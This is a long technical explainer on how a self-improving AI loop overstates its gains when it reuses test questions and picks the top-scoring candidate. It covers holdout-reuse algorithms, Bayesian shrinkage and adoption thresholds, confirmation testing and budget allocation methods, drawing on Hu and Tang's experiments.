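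The proof shows that, with high probability, every answer is within a tolerance τ of the candidate's true accuracy, as long as fewer than B candidates have seriously misleading training scores. The holdout has to grow with log(m)/τ², where m is the number of candidates, and with B. So the developer can test a very large number of candidates if few of them overfit. The proof assumes that the holdout points are independent draws from the population of interest and that scores lie between 0 and 1.

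For 1,000 candidates, a budget of ten and a tolerance of 5 points at 95% confidence, the theorem requires roughly 70 million holdout points. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's constants for direct use. In a simulation with much less noise and 10,000 holdout points, Thresholdout still kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. The analyst still found a good classifier when 20 of the attributes did predict the label.

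Thresholdout suits a system whose training scores are usually reliable. If an AI writes each candidate to fix particular failures in its training set, most candidates may overfit that set, and Thresholdout's budget will run out quickly.

Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, is closer to a loop that only accepts or rejects. The developer can ask the holdout any yes-or-no question, such as whether a candidate beats the incumbent by a given margin, until the number of yes answers reaches a budget. The proof again counts the sequences of answers that could have come before a test. If a candidate fixed in advance has a probability of at most β of a false yes, one that depends on earlier answers has a probability of at most β times that count. For the 80th test with a budget of three yes answers, the theorem's multiplier is about 85,000. To keep the chance of a false yes on that test below 5%,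 the margin must be nearly five standard deviations of the noise, compared with 1.64 for a single test.

This count assumes that the proposer learns only the yes or no. In Hu and Tang's early runs, the proposer also read selection questions that the incumbent got wrong, which reveals much more.

### Lock-in

Reuse also changes how later candidates compare with the incumbent. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's score error minus the incumbent's. Suppose the incumbent's score is 8 points too high. An accurately scored rewrite that is truly 5 points better will appear 3 points worse, so greedy acceptance rejects it. The inflated score also blocks many harmful rewrites that a fresh test would have let through. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*.

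Candidates that inherit the incumbent's luck need a smaller true gain to beat it. In the example of the 20 edits, a further edit that leaves the earlier lucky answers alone starts from the same inflated score, so the luck cancels out of its measured gain. A complete rewrite loses the luck and would need a true gain of nearly 19 points just to match the incumbent's score. Lock-in should therefore favor small edits over complete rewrites, although Hu and Tang did not test this.

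The measurements are consistent with this mechanism but don't prove it. With 16 questions, the measured gains of changes that replaced an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the fresh-test model implies. An incumbent score inflated by luck would produce this difference, because a candidate has to beat that score to show any gain.

It is harder to tell whether the bar also blocks real improvements. In runs with 256 questions, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on held-out questions fell only from 50% to 16%, which suggests that greedy acceptance was missing many improvements. But most of these late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement, and may not be real.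 The share that improved by more than 1.8 points on held-out questions fell from 32% to 2.3%, much like the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set.

One small experiment compared reused and fresh tests directly. On the question-sorting task with 64 selection questions, Hu and Tang ran the loop three times each way:

| | Same questions every round | New questions every round |
|---|---|---|
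| Changes adopted, all three runs | 16 | 33 |
| Share of adopted changes that were harmful | 25% | 39% |
| Final held-out gain | 21.3 points | 14.4 points |

Fresh questions, the standard remedy, gave the worse result. Drift would explain this, because most proposals after the first round are harmful, so a rule that adopts twice as many changes also adopts more harmful ones. But three runs are weak evidence, and the difference in the share of harmful changes could easily be chance. The runs with fresh questions also produced fewer usable candidates per round, 2.3 compared with 3.1. The proposer received failures from the selection set, so changing the questions also changed the information it worked from.

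Even if lock-in did help here, it is an unreliable safeguard. The score a candidate must beat depends on how lucky the incumbent was, and the best candidates have to beat it too.

### Why human researchers overfit so little

Machine-learning researchers reused public test sets for years, and later checks found less harm than the theory allows. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) scored existing image classifiers on a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The best models led older ones by more on the new images than on the original test set, and the paper concludes that tuning on the test score had not caused overfitting.

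*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the check to ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, with new test sets built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped significantly, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, gains from tuning on the old test should have shrunk on the new one. The paper instead attributes the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

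*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Contestants could repeatedly check their progress against one hidden test set, and the organizers used a second set only once, to determine the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting. The competitions covered many kinds of data and model, so the finding doesn't depend on the practices of image researchers.

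Blum and Hardt had already suggested an explanation in 2015. An analyst who uses the test only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect running the Ladder. A greedy loop doesn't do this, because it adopts any candidate that gets even one more question right.

The number of tries also matters. In the photo competition that Blum and Hardt reran, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, about nine each, and the public test had 3,600 labels. On yes-or-no labels, even the majority-vote attack would gain only about one percentage point from nine submissions. Hu and Tang's loop scores up to 80 candidates over 20 rounds, on as few as 16 questions. With 80 random answer lists and 16 yes-or-no questions, the attack would reach an apparent accuracy of about 87%. Rewriting an instruction exploits luck much less effectively than choosing each answer, but with this many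 tries per question, the number of tries no longer limits the damage.

A third explanation is that contestants' models make similar mistakes. When Blum and Hardt split the competition's private test data in different ways, the scores of the top 50 submissions tended to rise and fall together. They attributed this to related classifiers failing on the same items. The explanation probably applies in part to an AI choosing among rewrites of one instruction, since those also share much of their error. It would apply less to a proposer that reads the failed selection questions and writes rules for them.

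Kaggle contestants also had a reason to avoid overfitting, because the second test set decided the final ranking. A self-improvement loop has no such check unless its designers add one. Hu and Tang's bank-message runs, whose scores rose without any real gain, had no such check. Score inflation in those runs was much smaller with 256 questions than with 16, which suggests that test size is an important part of the explanation for the human results.

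*PACE* argues that a larger test only postpones the problem, because the number of comparisons keeps growing with the length of the run. How strong this objection is depends on how the inflation grows. If it follows √(k/n), as in the majority-vote attack, the test has to grow in proportion to the number of candidates to keep inflation constant. If it follows √(log k/n), as it does for candidates fixed in advance, a test twice as large can handle vastly more candidates at the same inflation. Hu and Tang's runs lasted at most 25 rounds, too few to show which pattern a loop of thousands of rounds would follow.

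## Can the scores be corrected without more testing?

The normal model that predicts the overstatement can also be used to remove it. A system that knows how noisy its test is, and how much its proposals usually vary in quality, can work out how much of a high score is probably luck and subtract that part without grading more answers. Smith and Winkler proposed this method, which they called "disciplined skepticism". The correction is only as good as its assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about where those assumptions should come from.

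### Combining a score with prior expectations

Smith and Winkler start from a *prior*, a probability distribution for how good the options are expected to be before seeing any test results. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities with new evidence, combines the prior with the test results to give a new distribution for each option. The average of that distribution is the option's *posterior mean*. The decision-maker then ranks the options by posterior mean instead of by raw estimate.

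For candidate upgrades in the normal model, the prior is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The posterior mean is a weighted average of μ and the measured gain. Each weight is the inverse of a variance, 1/s² for the prior and 1/e² for the test, so the noisier the test, the less the score counts. Rearranging the weighted average gives

posterior mean = μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (measured gain − μ)

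Shrinkage keeps only the real share of a candidate's lead over the average proposal, which is the fraction in brackets. In the running example, where s is 2 points and e is 3.16, that share is 29%. If the average proposal is as good as the incumbent, a measured gain of 7 points shrinks to 2. If the average proposal is 5 points worse than the incumbent, the same 7-point gain is 12 points above average. Shrinkage keeps 3.4 of those 12 points, so the best estimate of the candidate's true gain is 3.4 − 5 = −1.6 points.

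### Why shrunken scores do not disappoint

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, a 2019 blog post, gives the proof. A candidate's posterior mean is its average true gain over all the cases in which the test would produce the same scores. The system chooses using only the scores, so its choice adds no information about the chosen candidate's true gain beyond what the scores provide. The chosen candidate's average true gain therefore equals its posterior mean, and the average disappointment is zero.

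The blog post adds that, for every possible set of scores, ranking by posterior mean picks the candidate with the highest average true gain, so no other way of using the scores can do better on average. Smith and Winkler do not address this point explicitly. Shrinkage therefore gives better choices as well as more accurate forecasts, except where ranking by raw score would always pick the same candidate.

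The proof also shows why the formula has no term for the number of candidates. A measured gain of 7 points shrinks to the same value whether the system scored 10 candidates or 10,000, whereas a significance test has to become stricter as the number of candidates grows.

The drawback of shrinkage is that it biases the score for a candidate of given quality, whereas the raw score is unbiased. A candidate with a true gain of 6 points, three standard deviations above an average of zero, gets a raw score of 6 on average, which shrinks to 1.7. Smith and Winkler, in a passage that a commenter quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, answer that a decision-maker knows the scores but not the true values, so the estimate should be right on average given the scores actually seen.

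### When shrinkage changes the winner

Shrinkage preserves the order of equally tested candidates, but it can change the order when some have been tested less than others. Suppose the average proposal matches the incumbent, and one candidate scores 4 points above the incumbent on 400 questions while another scores 7 points above it on 50. With the variance per question from the running example, shrinkage leaves the first with 62% of its measured gain and the second with 17%. Their posterior mean gains are 2.5 and 1.2 points, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice.

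Picking the highest raw score is a worse mistake in a wide search. Suppose a system tests 500 candidates on 50 questions each and another 500 on 400 questions each. The best score averages 14.9 points in the first group and 7.7 in the second, so the highest raw score nearly always belongs to a poorly tested candidate, whose true gain averages 2.5 points. Shrinkage nearly always selects the top scorer in the well-tested group, whose true gain averages 4.8 points.

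Systems that test in stages create this kind of imbalance. Hu and Tang mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and evaluates its variants on progressively larger sets of tasks. If such a system compares a variant that has passed only the first stage with one that has passed every stage, raw scores favor the less-tested variant.

Sweeping rewrites have noisier measured gains than small edits, even on the same questions, but their true gains probably vary more too. If the variance of the true gains and the variance of the noise are larger by the same factor, shrinkage keeps the same fraction of the measured gain for rewrites as for small edits.

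### Is the overstatement harmless if the best candidate still wins?

Another commenter under that post argues that the correction will usually leave the choice unchanged, so it is mainly useful for setting expectations and budgets. This is right for a choice among equally tested candidates. But a self-improving system also has to decide whether to adopt the winner at all, and the argument fails for that decision because it compares a noisy estimate of the winner's gain with the incumbent's gain over itself, which is exactly zero.

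Adopting a candidate improves the system on average only if the candidate's posterior mean is above zero. Solving the shrinkage formula for the measured gain gives the *adoption threshold*:

adopt if measured gain > −μe²/s²

In the running example, where the average proposal is 5 points worse than the incumbent, the threshold is 5 × 10/4 = 12.5 points. The best of 1,000 candidates measures +7.1 on average, but its true gain averages −1.5. Greedy acceptance adopts the best candidate from almost every batch, so it records large improvements while the system gets worse on average. With the threshold, the system adopts a change in only about one batch in 700.

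Hu and Tang prove that, when the noise is independent and the system knows μ, s and e, this rule gives the largest expected true improvement in a single round, though it ignores how a change affects later rounds. They also point out that greedy acceptance, whose threshold is zero, is then optimal only if μ is zero. If most proposals are helpful, the threshold is negative, and the system should adopt some candidates that score slightly below the incumbent, because their low scores are more likely due to noise than to worse quality.

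The same reasoning applies to changes that have drawbacks. Suppose a longer instruction slows the system down and is worth adopting only if its true gain is at least 1 point. A system whose average proposal performs as well as the incumbent should then require a measured gain of 3.5 points. If it took scores at face value, it would accept any candidate with a measured gain above 1 point.

Errors that all candidates share make the calculation slightly longer. Suppose that half the noise variance in the running example comes from a shared error, and the system scores ten candidates. Hu and Tang's formula then keeps 44% of a candidate's lead over its batch's average, but only 7% of the difference between that average and μ. It keeps less of the second difference because, when all ten candidates look good at once, an unlucky test of the incumbent is a more likely explanation than ten unusually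 good proposals.

### Where could the prior come from?

The easiest way to estimate s² is from the loop's own records. The system can estimate the noise variance from how often two candidates disagree on a question, then subtract it from the total variance of the measured gains within a round.

Hu and Tang tested this on runs where they also scored every candidate on the held-out set. With 16 questions, the winners' measured lead over their batch differed from their held-out lead by 5.0 points on average. Shrinking the measured lead by the estimated fraction reduced the difference to at most 0.6 points. Estimates of the fraction from single runs were much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

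One run gives little information about the real variance among candidates. In the running example, the total variance is 14, of which 4 is real. A batch of ten candidates estimates the total with a standard error of about 6.6, which is larger than the real variance the system is trying to find. Twenty such batches reduce the standard error to 1.5, provided the proposals stay equally varied.

The rule can fail when the estimate of s² is wrong. In an early version of Hu and Tang's system, the estimate collapsed towards zero. The formula then gave the scores no weight and returned μ for every candidate, and the rule adopted changes that had scored below the incumbent. Hu and Tang then required a positive measured gain as well as a positive posterior mean.

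The proposal mean μ is harder to estimate from the records. When questions are reused, the incumbent's score on them is inflated, which makes the average proposal look worse than it is. A threshold calculated from such records would therefore be too high.

A second source is a pilot run, in which the developer scores every candidate on a large separate set of questions. Hu and Tang's pilots gave the proposal means and spreads below, in points. The thresholds assume independent noise, 16 questions and a variance of 0.1 per question, which is within the range Hu and Tang observed.

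| Model and task | First round: μ, s | Threshold | Later rounds: μ, s | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, sorting questions | +5.6, 8.6 | −4.7 | −9.4, 7.1 | +11.7 |
| Larger model, sorting questions | +4.9, 4.8 | −13.3 | −7.2, 7.2 | +8.7 |
| Small model, bank messages | −6.8, 6.1 | +11.4 | −4.6, 5.1 | +11.1 |
| Small model, school mathematics | −7.7, 5.1 | +18.5 | −2.8, 7.6 | +3.0 |

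On the question-sorting task, most rewrites become harmful after the first round and the right threshold changes sign, so a single prior for the whole run would be wrong both before and after that. The pilots were also imperfect, because the mathematics row rests on one run, and Hu and Tang later found that their procedure had subtracted too much noise, which makes the spreads too small and the thresholds too strict.

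On isolated decisions with fresh questions, the pilot prior was still useful. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule gained 0.77 points more per decision than greedy acceptance (interval 0.60 to 0.93), mainly because it adopted an upgrade in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. With 128 questions, the advantage was only 0.08 points and could be due to chance. Over whole runs on reused questions, the Bayesian rule did not beat greedy acceptance.

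One of these results casts doubt on the bell-shaped prior. Under a normal model, a candidate with a positive posterior mean is more likely to help than to harm, but 59% of the changes that the Bayesian rule adopted in the 16-question test were harmful. The adopted changes must have included a minority of large improvements that outweighed the losses, most of which were smaller. Replacing the normal prior with the actual distribution of gains from the pilot did not help, although that version treated all the noise as independent.

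Pilots require a lot of testing, so Hu and Tang checked whether a prior from one setting works in another. With 16 questions, a prior from a different model on the same task beat greedy acceptance by 0.88 points per decision. A prior from a different task beat greedy acceptance by 0.60 points, but did no better than an ordinary significance test, which needs no prior. Hu and Tang recommend a conservative default when no matching pilot exists.

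A system that has been running for a long time has a third source for the prior, its own past upgrades. The record has to include rejected candidates, because the prior describes everything the system proposes and the adopted changes are a selected sample. It also has to use gains measured on held-out data, because the gains measured at adoption contain the overstatement that the prior is supposed to remove.

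A developer who is unsure of μ can use a *hierarchical* model, which treats μ as uncertain. The estimates shrink towards a compromise between the developer's initial guess at μ and the average score of the current batch. Smith and Winkler suggest this approach, and Gelman and two co-authors used a similar one. The model protects against a bad guess at μ, but the developer still has to specify how far off the guess could be.

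### How well shrinkage corrected a loop's reported gains

Hu and Tang also asked whether a loop could correct its own figure for total progress. For the instruction each run was using at the end of round 19, they compared three measures of improvement over the starting instruction: the gain the loop recorded on its selection set, the same gain with each adopted candidate's lead over its batch shrunk by the loop's own estimate, and the gain on held-out questions. The table gives the errors of the first two, in points.

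| Selection questions | Average error, raw record | Typical error, raw record | Average error, shrunk | Typical error, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +10.8 | 15.5 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 64 | +6.1 | 9.0 | −0.7 | 7.6 |
| 256 | +1.8 | 4.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |

With 16 questions, shrinkage removed nearly all of the average overstatement over 151 runs. It helped much less for individual runs. The typical error, measured as the root-mean-square, which counts large misses heavily, was still 10.7 points, larger than the average true gain of 6.2 points. With 256 questions, shrinkage made the record slightly worse.

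The average error is small partly because opposite errors cancel. In runs with greedy acceptance and 16 questions, the average error for a single combination of model and task ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. On the question-sorting task, the first rewrites brought large real gains, and shrinkage removed part of them. On the bank messages and the mathematics problems, shrinkage removed too little. Hu and Tang attribute this to the incumbent's inflated score on reused questions, which shifts all the measured gains in a round by the same amount, so comparing candidates with each other cannot reveal it.

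### Corrections that do without a prior

Developers who don't trust any prior might prefer a strict significance test, but passing one doesn't make a score accurate. In the running example, a candidate with a true gain of 2 points passes a one-sided test at the 5% level only 16% of the time, and when it passes, its measured gain averages 6.9 points. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that the exaggeration, relative to the true effect, grows as the test becomes less likely to detect that effect. They also show that when the chance of detection is below 50%, the usual confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should, and they conclude that results of this kind need shrinkage.

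Online companies have the same problem when they add up the measured benefits of all the features they launched. Hu and Tang cite a 2018 paper on this by Lee and Shen, then at Airbnb. If a company launches every feature whose measured gain exceeds a threshold t, each feature it tests adds on average e × φ((t − true gain)/e) to the overstatement of the total, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Lee and Shen's correction sums this term over every feature tested, including those not launched, using the measured gain in place of the unknown true gain.

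This substitution makes the correction incomplete. Suppose a loop tests one worthless change per round for 20 rounds, each with noise of 3.16 points, and adopts every change that scores above zero. Its recorded gains total about 25 points. The correction removes about 18 of them on average, leaving 7 points of improvement that never happened. The correction also adjusts only the total, so it can't be used to decide which changes to keep.

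*Inference on winners*, a set of methods from econometrics, corrects the score of a single winner. One version accounts for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up to be chosen. If the errors are independent and normal, the winner's score is then a draw from a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true gain that would make the observed score the median of that truncated curve, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low. A similar calculation gives a confidence interval that contains the true gain at least 95% of the time. Another version gives the same kind of guarantee on average over whichever option wins.

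The correction depends on how far the winner scored above the runner-up. Suppose the winner's measured gain is 8 points, with noise of 3.16 points. If the runner-up scored 2, the corrected gain is 7.9 points, because the winner would have won even with much less luck. If the runner-up scored 7, the corrected gain is 1.8, and if it scored 7.9, the corrected gain is about −61, which is not a useful estimate. Shrinkage gives 2.3 points in all three cases if the average proposal matches the incumbent. Near-ties are normal for a self-improving system that scores many similar rewrites, so this version of the method would often be nearly uninformative.

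Ben-Haim suggests avoiding probabilities. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most error units before its value falls below that minimum. If the required gain is 1 point, the earlier candidate that gained 4 points on 400 questions can be wrong by 1.9 units of its noise, and the one that gained 7 points on 50 questions can be wrong by 1.3. The method therefore ranks the better-tested candidate higher, as shrinkage does. But the best of 1,000 harmful proposals, with its measured gain of 7.1 points, can also be wrong by 1.9 units. The method can't distinguish it from a well-tested improvement because it uses no information about how good proposals usually are.

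### The dispute over priors

Ben-Haim looks for an alternative to the Bayesian remedy because he questions where the decision-maker would get the necessary probability distributions. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* had similar doubts. One wrote that the adjusted values still depend on prior estimates, so the procedure might only hide old mistakes.

In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a 2019 essay about choosing between charitable causes, Christian Smith argues that advising people to apply Bayes' rule with the right prior is a wrong-way reduction. In his view, the advice replaces a messy problem with a tidier one that is no easier to solve, because nobody knows the right prior for such questions. He favors options that look promising under several different models, distrusts those that look promising under only one, and prefers to learn more before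 deciding.

One reply in the discussion of the essay was that only the ordering of the options matters for a choice. Not knowing whether a correction is too large or too small is a difficulty for any method, and doesn't count against Bayesian probability in particular. Another reply, which applies directly to self-improving systems, was that using raw scores also assumes either that the average proposal is as good as the incumbent or that the noise is negligible. Hu and Tang's measurements contradict both assumptions for small tests after the first round.

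Smith's objection is much weaker for software upgrades than for charities, because a self-improving system draws hundreds of candidates from the same generator, and anyone with a held-out set can measure how good they typically are. A charity compares a few causes once and may never learn how good they were.

A measured prior can still be wrong, and the adoption threshold is sensitive to it. If the true proposal spread in the running example is 2 points and the developer believes it is 3, the threshold falls from 12.5 points to 5.6. The system then adopts the typical top scorer among 1,000 candidates, with a predicted gain of 0.7 points and an actual loss of 1.5. Shrinking scores with the wrong spread overstates the winner's gain by more as the search grows, from 1.1 points with ten candidates to 2.3 with 1,000, so a weaker form of the optimizer's curse returns.

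*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises a related puzzle. With a very wide prior, the posterior means are almost the same as the raw scores, yet the proof shows that only the raw scores disappoint. This is possible because the proof assumes that the true values come from the prior. If the true values are as widely scattered as the prior implies, the test rarely picks the wrong option and there is hardly any curse to correct. If the prior is wider than the real spread, as it naturally is when little is known, part of the bias remains.

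Some evidence suggests that moderate errors in the model are tolerable. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a correction in simulations and on real experiments at Meta. They report that it gave less bias and more reliable intervals than existing methods, even when the data substantially violated its assumptions. The result may not carry over to a loop in its first few rounds, which has far less information about typical effects than a company that runs thousands of similar experiments.

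Rare measurement faults are a more serious problem for the standard formula. In the earlier example of a timer that gives one candidate in a thousand a large spurious bonus, a measured speed-up of 35 points is almost certainly a fault, and the candidate's true gain is zero on average. Shrinkage that assumes normal errors keeps 29% of that speed-up and gives an estimate of 10 points. A model that allowed for faults would discard the score entirely, but the developer would have to suspect such faults before choosing that model.

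## How much extra testing corrects the bias?

Every correction based on the scores alone depends on an assumption about the noise or about how good proposals usually are. A system that can grade more answers can avoid both assumptions by scoring the chosen candidate again on questions that weren't used to choose it.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that scoring the winner on fresh questions removes the bias. Suppose each candidate has two independent, unbiased estimates of its gain, A from the selection set and B from fresh questions. The system picks the candidate with the highest A and reports that candidate's B. In the cases where a particular candidate wins, its A is probably too high, but the error in its B is independent of all the A scores, so it still averages zero. This is true for every candidate, so the reported gain is right on average.

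This argument holds for any number of candidates. In the worked example, with 100 selection questions, the top scorer among 10,000 candidates has a measured gain of 14.4 points and a true gain of 4.1. Its measured gain on a fresh test averages 4.1, as it would if the system had tried only that candidate. The only remaining error is random, with a standard deviation of √(v/m) for m fresh questions, where v is again the variance that one question contributes.

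The incumbent also has to answer the fresh questions, because its old score is probably inflated too. The old scores, like the old votes on Chatbot Arena, have to be left out of the new estimate. If a system with 100 candidates pools the 100 selection questions with 860 fresh ones, 0.7 of the original 6.7 points of overstatement remains.

### How many fresh questions does a confirmation need?

Suppose the system adopts a candidate only if its gain on the fresh questions exceeds z₁ standard errors. With z₁ = 1.645, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent passes 5% of the time. A candidate with a true gain of δ passes with 80% probability if δ lies a further 0.84 standard errors (z₂) above that bar. Setting δ equal to (z₁ + z₂)√(v/m) and solving for m gives the sample size:

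m = v(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

For these error rates, (z₁ + z₂)² is 6.18. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. The table gives m for three values of v that cover the range in Hu and Tang's runs.

| True gain to confirm | v = 0.03 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 5 points | 75 | 250 | 500 |
| 2.7 points | 260 | 860 | 1,700 |
| 1 point | 1,900 | 6,200 | 12,400 |

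The 2.7-point row is the running example with 100 candidates, where v is 0.1 and the winner's true gain averages 2.7 points. Confirming a gain of that size takes about 860 fresh questions. Both versions must answer each question, so confirmation adds about 1,720 graded answers to the 10,000 used to screen the candidates.

The 80% figure applies to a candidate whose true gain is exactly 2.7 points. Winners' true gains have a standard deviation of about 1.75 points, and roughly one winner in 16 is worse than the incumbent. About two thirds of all winners pass. Requiring a pass also brings back a little of the selection effect, because a candidate is more likely to pass if the fresh questions happen to suit it. Winners that pass have fresh scores about 0.3 points too high on average.

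The variance v can be large even when a change does very little, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Hu and Tang found that the starting instruction's results on the school mathematics problems differed between runs on up to 9.8% of the questions. That alone would give a v of nearly 0.1. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces this part of the noise without any new questions.

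### Should every candidate get a full test?

Instead of screening first, a system could test every candidate strictly enough to keep the chance of any false pass below 5%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each must pass at the 0.05% level, which raises the threshold from 1.645 to 3.29 standard errors. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-point gain then takes about 2,400 questions per candidate, 2.8 times as many as testing a single candidate would. With 10,000 candidates, the threshold is 4.42 standard errors and each candidate needs about 3,800 questions, or 4.5 times as many.

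The number of questions needed grows slowly because the normal distribution has a thin tail. Making a false pass K times rarer adds only about 2 ln K to the square of the passing bar, and the number of questions is proportional to a similar square.

Every candidate has to answer every question, so the test requires about 240,000 graded answers for 100 candidates and 38 million for 10,000. Screening 100 candidates and confirming one takes fewer than 12,000 graded answers.

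Testing 100 candidates on 2,400 questions each lets the system choose much better, raising the winner's average true gain from 2.7 points to 4.8. The system may also find several separate improvements in the same batch. The full test looks even more attractive if answers are easy to grade but labelled questions are scarce, because all the candidates can share the same 2,400 questions, while screening and confirming already uses 960.

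### Dividing a fixed budget

Most systems can't multiply their computing budget by twenty. Suppose the running example has exactly 10,000 graded answers to spend on candidates in one round. It can try many candidates on a few questions each or a few candidates on many:

| Candidates | Questions each | Measured gain | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 33.1 | 1.3 | 31.8 |
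| 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 400 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The first row is only approximate, because the average of ten right-or-wrong answers is far from a bell curve, but the pattern is clear. The widest search has the best test results and the smallest real improvement. The narrowest search has almost accurate test results, but with only five candidates it rarely has a very good one to choose.

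The best split is near 25 or 30 candidates, though anything from 20 to 50 gives between 3.0 and 3.1 points. If the proposals differed more, with a spread of 5 points instead of 2, about 100 candidates on 100 questions each would be best, because good candidates would stand out after fewer questions.

In this setting, setting aside 2,000 of the 10,000 answers for a confirmation test lowers the winner's expected gain only slightly, from 3.1 to 2.9 points. The system uses those 2,000 answers to test both the winner and the incumbent on 1,000 fresh questions, and the other 8,000 to screen 25 candidates on 320 questions each.

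Hu and Tang compared runs with 16 and 256 validation questions at an equal budget of 2,250 graded answers. They used GEPA, a program that improves a model's instruction by having another model reflect on its failures, and returns the version with the best score on a reused set of validation questions. Runs with 16 questions found 91 versions on average, and runs with 256 found nine. On the question-sorting task, the real gains were nearly the same, at 18.5 points with 16 questions and 19.0 with 256. On bank messages they were 3.7 and 0.8, a difference that could be chance. The overstatement on question sorting was 26.5 points with 16 questions and about zero with 256.

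This agrees with the flat optimum in the model, but counting only graded answers makes the wide search look more efficient than it is. The 16-question runs called the model that writes new versions 107 times on average, compared with ten times or fewer in the 256-question runs. If each proposal takes a lot of compute, the best split moves towards fewer candidates and longer tests.

Hu and Tang also tried MIPROv2, another optimizer, which writes its list of instructions in advance and then searches among them. Because the list was already fixed, a larger validation set added testing without reducing the number of candidates. On question sorting, validating on 256 questions gave a real gain of 11.4 points, compared with 5.8 for 16 questions, but required sixteen times as much evaluation.

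### Testing in stages

It is much easier to tell which of two candidates is better than to measure by how much. Li and Gao (2022), in *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms*, point out that with n samples, the error of an estimate falls only as 1/√n, whereas the chance of ranking two options wrongly falls exponentially in n. For example, if two candidates are 5 percentage points apart and the difference in their scores on each question has a variance of 0.1, a 100-question test ranks them wrongly 6% of the time. A 400-question test does so less than 0.1% of the time, but it only halves the standard error of the difference.

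A system can discard poor candidates after a few questions and spend the rest of its budget on the promising ones. In the running example, it might screen 100 candidates on 50 questions each, then test the best ten on 500 new questions each and keep the one that scores highest. This uses the same 10,000 answers and yields an expected true gain of 3.7 points, compared with 3.1 for the best single-stage split. The winner's second-stage score is still about 1.3 points too high, because the winner was chosen for having the highest of ten scores.

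*Sequential halving* extends the idea to many stages. It comes from the study of *best-arm identification*, where the options are "arms", as on a row of slot machines, and the problem is to find the best one within a fixed number of pulls. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013. As *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) describes the method, it divides the budget equally among log₂ K stages, tests all surviving arms equally in each stage, and drops the worse half at the end of it. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) gives the number of pulls per arm as the total budget divided by the number of survivors times the number of stages, rounded down. For 100 candidates and 10,000 answers there are seven stages:

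| Stage | Candidates left | Questions for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 14 |
| 2 | 50 | 28 |
| 3 | 25 | 57 |
| 4 | 13 | 109 |
| 5 | 7 | 204 |
| 6 | 4 | 357 |
| 7 | 2 | 714 |

If the survivors carry their scores forward, a rough calculation puts the winner's average true gain near 4 points, compared with 5 for a perfect test of the same 100 candidates. But the finalists need 1,483 different questions, so the method better suits a system short of computing power than one short of labelled questions.

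Theory suggests that no method can do much better in general. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) recounts a result by Carpentier and Locatelli. With a budget of T pulls, no algorithm can always get the chance of ending with the wrong arm below about exp(−T/(H log K)), where K is the number of arms and H measures how hard they are to tell apart. Researchers had long assumed that some algorithm would achieve exp(−T/H). Because of the extra log K, searching more candidates takes a larger budget even when they don't increase H. Sequential halving comes close to this limit.

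For upgrades, though, the chance of missing the best candidate is a poor measure of failure. In the running example, the best and second-best of 100 candidates differ by 0.7 points on average. Separating two candidates that close takes about 12,000 questions each, but picking the second-best by mistake loses only 0.7 points. Li and Gao distinguish the *probability of correct selection* from the *expected opportunity cost*, the average difference between the best option and the chosen one, and the second is the better measure for a self-improving system.

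*Optimal computing budget allocation*, a method from the simulation of factories and other complex systems, uses the scores so far to decide where the next test should go. Its rule for the options behind the leader is that each should receive tests in proportion to its noise variance divided by the square of its distance from the leader. Close rivals and noisy ones therefore get the most. If Nᵢ is the number of tests for option i and σᵢ the standard deviation of one test, the leader should receive σ√(Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ²), where σ is its own standard deviation and the sum runs over all the others. Li and Gao describe the standard algorithm:

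1. Test every option a small, equal number of times.
2. Find the current leader and each option's distance from it.
3. Work out from the rule what share of the tests so far each option should have had.
4. Give the next test to the option furthest below its share.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then choose the leader.

Suppose two candidates trail the leader by 1 and 4 points, and the test scores of all three are equally noisy. Out of 1,000 tests, the rule assigns 485 to the leader, 484 to the candidate 1 point behind and 30 to the candidate 4 points behind.

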